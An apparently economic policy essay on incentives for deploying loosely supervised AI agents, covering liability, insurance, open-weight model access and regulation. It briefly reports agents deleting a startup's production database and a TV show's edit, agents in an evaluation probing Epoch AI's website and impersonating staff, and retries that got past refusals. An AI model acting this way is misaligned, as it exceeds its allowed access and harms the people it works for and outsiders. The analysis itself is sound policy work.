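If everyone in the bottom row ran a risk of exactly 1 in 10, this group would have a serious accident about once every six years under the bell curve and about 86 times a year under the power law. A survey of 603 people, the size of the one Lichtenberg describes, could often tell these two populations apart. On average, it would include about four people who accept more than 1 in 100 under the power law, and fewer than one under the bell curve. But it is too small to measure the bottom row, where even under the power law there is a 59 per cent chance of finding nobody. A real population needn't follow either curve, so we couldn't infer the number of people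 in the fourth row from the number in the third.

A much larger survey would help only if reckless people answered it honestly. Extortionists don't answer surveys about AI governance, and intelligence agencies don't disclose how they configure their AI. Deloitte spoke to managers involved in their organisation's agent strategy, and firms with such managers are probably more careful than firms without them. Anthropic's records cover many people, but only while they use its products. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

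Questionnaires can also miss recklessness in people who do answer. Rathbun's operator could truthfully have said that they used an isolated environment, kept the agent away from personal data and told it never to leak private information. Most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey would have reported the same precautions.

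## Whether looser AI pays the deployer who uses it

Rathbun's operator took more care to avoid their own losses than other people's, and many firms may do the same. Reckless firms should stay rare if dropping a safeguard loses them money, but if it makes them money, their rivals have a reason to drop it too.

### The price of a safeguard

Let *g* be the extra profit a firm makes in a year by loosening an agent's restraints, *p* the amount this adds to the yearly chance of a serious accident, and *L* the loss the firm itself would bear. A firm that cares only about its average profit will loosen when

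*g* > *p* × *L*

Harm to other people enters the rule only if the firm has to pay for it, through damages, fines or lost customers. To decide what is best for everybody, we would replace *L* with the whole harm, *H*. A deployer is shielded when its *L* is much smaller than *H*.

Firms can usually estimate *g* roughly. Suppose a hundred programmers each spend ten minutes a day approving an agent's actions, and their time costs $90 an hour. Over 220 working days, the approvals cost $330,000. If the worst accident would cost the firm $10 million, dropping the approvals pays as long as it raises the yearly chance of that accident by less than 3.3 percentage points.

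Estimating *g* requires comparing a supervised agent with the same agent unsupervised. General figures for the time AI saves are a poor guide, because they usually compare working with an agent to working without one. Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of the requests they saw, which suggests that most approvals took time without changing what the agent did. That figure doesn't measure how much damage the other 3 per cent would have caused.

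The chance of an accident is much harder to estimate, and experience can mislead. If loosening the AI adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, about 90 per cent of the firms that try it will go ten years without such an accident. Their rivals will see a decade of higher profits and may conclude that the safeguard was a waste of money.

### More harm than the firm can pay for

A firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell worked out how this limit changes incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. In the decision rule, *L* is therefore the smaller of the whole harm and the firm's assets.

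Suppose loosening an agent brings in $2 million a year and adds a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, five times the gain. A firm with $5 billion in assets would have to pay for all the harm, so it keeps the safeguard. A firm with $50 million expects to lose only $0.5 million a year, so it loosens the agent. The remaining $9.5 million of expected harm falls on other people. With these figures, any firm worth less than $200 million does better on average by loosening.

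The managers of the two firms could have the same attitude to risk. The smaller firm is a risk-tolerant deployer only because somebody else would bear most of the loss.

Firms also choose how much supervision to pay for. Suppose full supervision costs $2 million a year and leaves a 0.25 per cent chance of the billion-dollar accident. Part-time supervision costs $0.5 million and leaves a 0.5 per cent chance, and no supervision leaves a 1.25 per cent chance. The table adds the cost of supervision to the damages each firm expects to pay if it is legally liable for any accident it causes.

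| Supervision | Firm with $50 million | Firm with $400 million | Firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Part-time | $0.75 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Full | $2.1 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |

The poorest firm pays for no supervision, the middle one pays for some, and only the richest pays for the full amount, which is also the best choice for the public. Shavell proves more generally that people who might cause harm take no care below a certain level of wealth, and above it they take more care the more they have to lose.

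He also finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care. If courts set full supervision as the standard, a firm that met it would owe nothing after an accident. The $400 million firm would then choose full supervision, because it would cost $2 million, compared with an expected $2.5 million for part-time supervision. The $50 million firm would still choose no supervision. A negligence rule also requires courts to decide what counts as proper supervision of an AI agent, while developers keep changing what agents can do and how people oversee them.

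A rich company can give itself a poor company's incentives by running the agent through a subsidiary that owns very little. Shavell notes that courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay. But managers may also fear losing their jobs and reputations, not only a judgment against the firm. Both the parent's wealth and the managers' fate mattered in the best-known case of an AI deployer losing its business after an accident.

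### A robotaxi company loses its permit

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator.

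Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds: the vehicles weren't safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Mathews's *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024) reports that Cruise grounded its fleet and parted ways with almost all its executives. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

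The criminal penalty hurt Cruise far less than losing its permit did. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement to drop the case if Cruise met its terms. Cruise cost GM about $1.3 billion in 2024, so the fine equalled less than four hours of spending.

The crash was not the only reason Cruise failed. *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* reports that GM blamed growing competition and the time and resources it would need to expand. Cruise was bringing in little revenue, and a consultant whom Mathews interviewed thought profits were still a long way off. Removing the driver also saved less money than it might seem, because the company needed many workers to test, repair and remotely assist the cars. But the suspension came while its main rival, Waymo, was expanding,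 and Cruise never recovered its position. Similarly, Uber sold its self-driving business two years after one of its cars killed a woman in 2018.

We can't separate the punishment for the crash from the punishment for concealing part of it. An equally careless company might have got its permit back sooner if it had been more honest, or might never have lost it if it had been luckier.

### A safer company also gets suspended

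Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a much better record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

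California nevertheless barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier. In another incident, a car had tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but the state called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. It kept operating on city streets, where it says it provides more than half a million rides a week.

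California acted against Cruise after a woman was badly hurt, but against Waymo after near misses. Acting on near misses raises *L* for a careless company before it causes a disaster, which gives a company that expects this a reason to fix small faults. The suspension also suggests that a good average record doesn't protect a company from losing business over one dangerous habit.

Waymo is also an example of reduced oversight that seems to save lives. Its cars have nobody in the driver's seat, and so less human supervision than almost any earlier car, but they are involved in fewer injury crashes. If looser systems spread because they are both cheaper and safer, their spread is not a sign of recklessness. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that Waymo's software changes constantly, so past miles may be weak evidence about today's car, and that remote staff still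 help when a car gets into difficulty.

Customers have trouble rewarding the safer company. The IIHS researchers identified 89 crashes involving Waymo cars and 50 involving Cruise cars that were serious enough to report to the police. Some of these happened while a person was supervising the car. But only Waymo disclosed how far its cars had driven without anyone supervising, so nobody outside Cruise could tell which company crashed more often per mile. Passengers have the same personal interest in safety as people who fly, but these figures wouldn't have helped them choose between the two companies.

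Robotaxis are also unusually easy to police. Each has a known owner and drives on public roads, and its operator needs a permit that a regulator can suspend quickly. A firm that lets an AI agent handle its purchasing needs no such permit, and few outsiders would see the agent make a mistake.

### Nine seconds and a 30-hour outage

In April 2026, a coding agent with too much access used a single command to delete the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the cloud provider's system allowed the same command to wipe the backups, which led to a 30-hour outage. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a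 routine task.

That October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent was running unsupervised and had access to the production server.

Markets are best at correcting accidents like these. They happened fast, everyone could see what had gone wrong, and much of the loss fell on the business that had given the agent its access. A manager who has lost months of work has a strong reason to restrict the next agent, or at least to keep a backup it can't reach, and competitors can learn the same lesson without suffering the loss.

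We know much less about how often this happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. That would be nearly 2 per cent of businesses running agents if there were 10,000 of them, but about one in 50,000 if there were ten million. We can't calculate *p* from this count without knowing how many agents did no damage, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about their accidents.

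Over half of UK firms say an agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026). Taken at face value, this suggests that most such accidents are cheap, because if they regularly ruined companies, half the country's firms would not have survived one. Frequent small losses could still make firms more careful, but managers could also come to see an agent's mistakes as an ordinary cost of doing business.

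### When the victims aren't the customers

The Grok scandal was different because it mostly harmed people who weren't using the product. In early January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were turning ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI tightened its limits on editing pictures of real people.

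On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The scandal didn't stop the deal, but investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before it broke, so the deal is weak evidence that they liked the looser limits. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI the following month, which makes it harder to tell from xAI's finances what the scandal cost.

Grok had largely done what its users asked, so they had no reason to leave. Someone whose photograph a stranger had altered could complain, sue or ask a government to act, but had no xAI subscription to cancel. The pressure to tighten the limits came largely from public anger and governments. Customers alone would have left *L* in the decision rule close to zero.

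### Harm that nobody sends a bill for

A firm with plenty of money may also escape paying if victims can't find it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and set it beside the judgment-proof problem. Let *t* be the chance that victims can trace the harm to the firm and make it pay. The rule becomes

*g* > *p* × *t* × *L*

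The $5 billion firm kept its safeguard because, without it, the firm expected to gain $2 million a year but pay $10 million a year for the harm. If victims could trace the harm to the firm less than one time in five, it would expect to pay less than $2 million and would loosen too. AI agents can make tracing difficult. Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and if a purchasing agent steals a supplier's prices, the supplier may notice only that it keeps losing contracts.

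Delay has a similar effect. A company that demands a 10 per cent annual return values a $10 million loss twenty years from now at about $1.5 million today, which again is less than the gain. By then the managers who made the decision will probably have left, and the company may no longer exist. An agent that slowly fills a hospital's records with small errors would therefore give its deployer much less reason to be careful than one that deletes the records overnight, even if the slow errors eventually killed more people.

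A deployer can also avoid paying for harm that is spread among many victims. If an agent overcharges a million people by $20 each, the total harm is $20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions exist partly to solve this. Blame is also harder to assign when several companies are involved. The PocketOS accident involved a startup, the maker of a coding tool, the developer of a model and a cloud provider, and each could blame something another had done. When a hundred firms' agents all push up the price of the same goods, it may be impossible to say how much any one of them contributed.

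In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to trace harm to a company. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

States and criminals are partly exempt from this kind of correction. A gang has no licence to lose, hides its assets and expects to be hard for its victims to find, so *t* is small. A government can often limit the right to sue it, can classify the evidence, and pays any damages with taxpayers' money. In a war, *g* may be so large that almost any *p* looks acceptable.

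Both still lose out when an agent disobeys *them*, so this gap weakens the pressure for restraint much more than the pressure for obedience.

### Making deployers pay before the accident

Compulsory liability insurance is the most obvious remedy for firms that can't pay the damages they cause. Suppose the law requires every firm in the earlier example to carry $1 billion of cover, and insurers charge exactly the damages they expect to pay. If insurers can see how much supervision a firm provides, its premium is $12.5 million with none, $5 million with part-time supervision and $2.5 million with full supervision. Adding the cost of supervision gives every firm the same totals as the $5 billion firm in the table. Even the $50 million firm now chooses full supervision, if it can afford the premium.

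The result reverses if insurers can't see the supervision. The premium is then the same whatever the firm does, and the insurer will pay for any accident, so the firm has no reason to supervise. Insurers foresee this and charge everyone $12.5 million. The $400 million firm, which would have paid for part-time supervision without insurance, now provides none, and its chance of causing the accident rises from 0.5 to 1.25 per cent. Shavell warns about this effect, but he also finds a benefit, since a firm facing a $12.5 million premium will stop using the agent unless it is worth at least that much.

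It is unclear how well insurers could monitor AI. Shavell expects them to monitor safety devices better than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Using AI agents involves both. An insurer could probably read a firm's settings and confirm that a spending cap exists, though the firm might change it the next day. The insurer could also check a log to confirm that a manager approved every contract, but not that the manager read any of them. When Anthropic's testers came across a plainly dangerous command, fewer than one in seven refused it, and a log would have recorded that the others approved it.

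Insurers can run out of money too. Suppose one insurer covers a thousand unsupervised firms, each with a 1.25 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect 12 or 13 a year and can set its premiums accordingly. But if all the firms run the same model, a single flaw could produce claims of $1 trillion in a week, which would make the insurer judgment-proof as well.

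Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion puts the firm's own assets back at risk, much as a legal ban on liability insurance would. By Shavell's reasoning, this should make wealthy firms more careful if their insurers could not monitor them, but it could make them less careful if insurers had been rewarding good supervision with lower premiums. The $50 million firm in the example would still choose no supervision.

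The law could instead require deployers to hold a minimum level of assets before using a dangerous agent. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, objects that this may undesirably shut out some firms. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. An owner willing to pay the $100,000 might not have several million in assets. With AI, such a rule would favour the largest companies, including some whose safety record is no better than a startup's.

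Another proposal, from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is to charge firms extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. This penalizes the judgment-proof firm while it can still pay. Suppose that running an agent unsupervised adds a 30 per cent yearly chance of such an accident, and courts charge an extra $10 million each time. The $50 million firm then expects to lose a further $3 million a year, more than the $2 million it gains by loosening. But a court would have to judge how close a minor accident came to being a disaster, perhaps from the firm's own records alone. Heavier damages would also give the firm more reason to leave things out of those records, as Cruise did.

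## Whether a reckless deployer can obtain a capable system

A firm can profit from loosening the constraints on its agent only if the agent is capable. Few organisations can train such an agent, so most deployers choose from what a small number of developers supply. If those developers could turn away every reckless customer, the number of reckless customers would hardly matter.

The hundredth firm can easily obtain a capable system, because it rents an ordinary agent and changes only its own settings. Access is an obstacle mainly for deployers who want something that suppliers forbid, as an extortion gang would, or who don't want a supplier monitoring their use.

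### Renting, downloading, copying, stealing and building

The easiest way to get a capable system is to pay for a hosted service, where the model stays on the supplier's computers and customers send it requests. Anyone with a payment card can do this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $2 for every million tokens it reads and $10 for every million it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

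A supplier that hosts its model can monitor requests, ban users, fix safeguards that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model at any time. A banned gang can open another account under a false name or buy access from an illegal reseller, but each new account gives the supplier another chance to catch it.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these controls for good, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can often train away a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again a few times.

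Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Paul (2026) reports in *Amazon launches Ergo* that anyone may run, modify and redistribute the model for free if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. An extortion gang won't follow the policy, and Amazon can't see what the gang does with the model on its own computers.

The gang still needs those computers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if the gang compresses each parameter to half a byte, it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold Ergo, and nineteen to hold Kimi. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gang could rent chips by the hour, but the cloud company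 could cut it off. It could also use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Distillation takes more skill. The deployer needs a model to start from, a great many answers from a stronger model, and enough chips to train the starting model on those answers. The stronger model's supplier can ban accounts that seem to be collecting answers, but it can't take back answers already collected. Whoever does the training also chooses which answers to use, and can leave out the refusals.

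US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all acted against what they describe as distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot says its earlier model, Kimi K3, improved because of original design changes. The Chinese commentator She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), adds that K3.1 Pro got better even after Anthropic strengthened its defences. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation. But it can't show how much distillation helped, and Moonshot could in principle have collected answers before the defences were strengthened.

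Theft could give a deployer the strongest models, including unreleased ones. The most plausible thieves are intelligence services, skilled hackers and employees. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a three-terabyte file, which takes nearly three days to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, copying takes four weeks, which gives the security team more time to notice. An employee who can carry the file out on a disk avoids this limit. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy, but the thief needs chips to run it.

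Finally, a state can build its own system, and then no AI company can cut it off, but this is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A government willing to be a few months behind could spend less. Amazon says it built the infrastructure for training Ergo from scratch in 11 months, so a rich newcomer can get fairly close to the leading developers quite quickly.

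### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models matter more to most reckless deployers than theft or a private research programme, because using one requires only a download and some hardware. How capable a system these deployers can obtain therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. The best open model from the United States, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

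Other estimates of the gap are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests probably overstate the open models' abilities, since developers may have trained them on the same or very similar questions. AISI tested hacking ability on 70 short tasks and in longer simulated attacks on computer networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general estimate and a separate one for hacking.

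| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index, May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, released June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

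The answer also depends on task length. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals on public tests and on private tasks kept out of Ergo's training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Model | DeepSWE, a public coding test | AI SWE, private | Ultra Long Horizon, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
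| Amazon Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous generation) | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |

Kimi beats Claude Fable 5.2 on the public test, but Fable completes more than five times as many of the longest tasks. Amazon has an interest in tests that favour Ergo, though that wouldn't explain why Ergo does so badly against the closed models there.

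Small differences in reliability could produce a gap like this. Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another 99.7 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake. They succeed 90 and 97 per cent of the time on a ten-step task, but 13 and 55 per cent on a 200-step task. A gang that wants an agent to run a long attack without help may therefore be further behind than the general index suggests. The disadvantage is smaller if the gang is willing to step in and correct the agent.

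AISI's simulated attacks support the same conclusion, though less strongly. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. On the short tasks, it was only four months behind. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

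Models a few months behind the best ones are also more useful than they used to be. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They can also do some harmful work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

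### Time to prepare, and a falling price

With a six-month lag, a gang can do in June roughly what the best closed model could do the previous December. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

How much that time helps depends on the danger. In hacking, it depends mostly on how the attacker compares with the defender. A bank that can fix its systems within three months should be ready before the open models arrive, but a hospital that takes 18 months will be exposed for a year. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders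 too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

Some dangers depend more on an absolute level of ability. If a model is good enough to guide someone through making a pandemic weapon, it remains good enough when a better model comes out. Governments could use the extra months to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile treatments, but the weapon-maker can get the same help by waiting. So a constant lag, which can keep a hacker behind indefinitely, only delays when a would-be mass murderer gets a particular ability.

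Price can also delay access, though not for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If a job costs $100,000 today and follows that trend, its cost after *t* years is

$100,000 / 13ᵗ

A job that only a large company would pay for today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two, so a hobbyist could soon afford it.

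Prices fall fastest for abilities that have only just appeared. Roodman and Bye report an initial fall of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declined steadily in between, a job that cost $100,000 when it first became possible would cost about $2,700 after one year and $290 after two. This pattern helps attackers, because defenders have had the least time to prepare for new abilities.

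The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, which are easier to mark than most work. One reader, Mira, commented under the article that finishing real work also requires retries, checking and a person's approval, and that their cost will probably fall much more slowly. This is a good objection for a careful firm, but a reckless firm skips much of the checking, so its costs may stay closer to the benchmark figures. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are subsidising AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may not last.

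Closed models are getting cheaper as well. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that this makes the threat from open models smaller than it looks. His argument is persuasive for ordinary customers, who have less reason to leave a supervised service that is both better and cheap. It hardly applies to someone who wants an open model because nobody can ban them from using it.

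### Systems that only a few can afford

The most dangerous systems may need far more computing power than a gang can buy. Ten thousand copies of a model, working together day and night, could overwhelm a country's defences even if a single copy might be harmless.

Amazon's figures give a rough idea of the cost of running agents. Ergo takes 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 for an average task in the AI SWE test, so one agent working around the clock would complete about a hundred such tasks a day for $142. Ten agents would cost about $520,000 a year, which a successful gang could afford. Ten thousand would cost about $520 million a year, which only large companies and states could afford. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the annual cost of ten thousand agents would drop to $40 million.

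Computing power is a barrier to the largest deployments, but for a deployment of any given size the barrier is temporary. It also does not stop small harmful jobs, like the $1,000 Firefox attacks. It protects best against dangers that require the attacker to keep pace with the biggest spenders. Lawful defenders also have the most computing power against those dangers.

If only a few organisations can run the most dangerous systems, the developers are among them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models are safe to release, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Restricting them to internal use would keep them from gangs unless somebody stole them, but the companies could still use them to write software,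 run experiments and help build the next model.

A developer that keeps a model for internal use is also a deployer, and an unusually powerful one, because it sets the model's permissions itself and no supplier can close its account. Market selection for obedience is also weaker, because no outside customer can see or reject the model. The developer's staff presumably want obedience at least as much as customers do, but they may be racing other developers, and they can't learn from the mistakes of thousands of other users before giving the model more freedom.

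Testing AI agents can affect outsiders even if nobody releases a new product. In October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The incident was minor, and Epoch AI says the agents reached no private data.

Keeping models internal also makes it harder for banks, hospitals and software maintainers to strengthen their defenses before open models catch up, because they need access to better models to do so. If the best models stay inside two or three companies, those companies would have to do much of the defensive work themselves or share the models with selected defenders. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a given score privately before any public model does, so the published lags probably understate how far ahead those developers are.

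### Licences and approvals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

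Internal testing matters because approval at release doesn't cover a developer that never releases its model. For open-weight models, approval is useful only if it comes by the time of release, because their developers have the least power to correct a mistake later. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't seem to cover open models so far.

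SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the $100,000 job would cost about $2,100 by then. If open models lagged closed ones by six months, they would by then have matched closed models released a year after Congress passed the law.

The companies also try to influence the rules that would bind them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

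### Slowing the leaders

SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits, which supporters call pacing, apply most directly to the internal deployments that customers can't see.

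If the leading developers slow down, the effect on other deployers depends on whether developers further back slow down too. Suppose open models are six months behind, and the leaders halve their pace for a year while everyone else keeps going at the same speed. The leaders make six months' worth of progress and the others make twelve, so the gap disappears. If the followers' progress never depended on the leaders, a gang using open models gets each new ability when it would have anyway, but defenders have less time to prepare for it.

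The followers probably depend on the leaders to some extent. They can learn from published research and from seeing what is possible, and they can train on a leader's outputs if the US accusations are right. If so, slower progress by the leaders would slow the followers too, and the gang would have to wait longer. It is unclear how much longer, because nobody has a good estimate of how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

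### Restricting copies instead of models

Some proposals focus on what a system does after someone has obtained it. In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict replication and treat variants of a model as "genetic material". Rana and Singh want agents to run inside sandboxes, which are sealed off from other systems, and would forbid them to rent cloud computers on their own.

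Licensing the trained model isn't enough, because a regulator could approve it and still know very little about the system that exists a month later. In a project called Continual Harness, an agent improved its own instructions, helper agents, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

Unlike a ban on reckless deployers, a rule against unsupervised copying can be enforced without first finding the deployer. Every copy needs a computer, so cloud companies could refuse to rent one unless an identifiable person takes responsibility for it. That would stop a reckless firm's AI purchasing agent from quietly renting servers for its helpers. It wouldn't stop a gang that owns its own chips, or an agent that breaks into other people's machines. Revoking an agent's digital signature has a similar weakness, since it affects only computers that check signatures.

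### The country that doesn't sign

National rules apply to developers and cloud companies inside one country, but a model can be downloaded from anywhere. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was Chinese, so a United States ban on open releases before Ergo came out would not have set a gang back. If China had banned them and the United States hadn't, the gang would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

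If both had done so, the gang could have turned to Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It scored 39.4 per cent on Amazon's private AI SWE tasks, close to the 40.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the previous generation. Each country that joined would have caused some delay, but the best model from any country that stayed out would still have been available everywhere. The bans would also not have affected weights that people had already downloaded.

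A government that refuses to sign may want a powerful system of its own. Other countries have some leverage over it, because advanced chips come from few suppliers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

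Smuggling weakens that leverage. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is slightly less than Anthropic spends on computing in a month, although the chips will last for years. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known about it.

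Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data centre, so a government would struggle to hide a huge programme completely. It could much more easily hide what it lets its models do, including how closely humans supervise them. A government that can't get enough chips to train a leading model can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on the chips it has.
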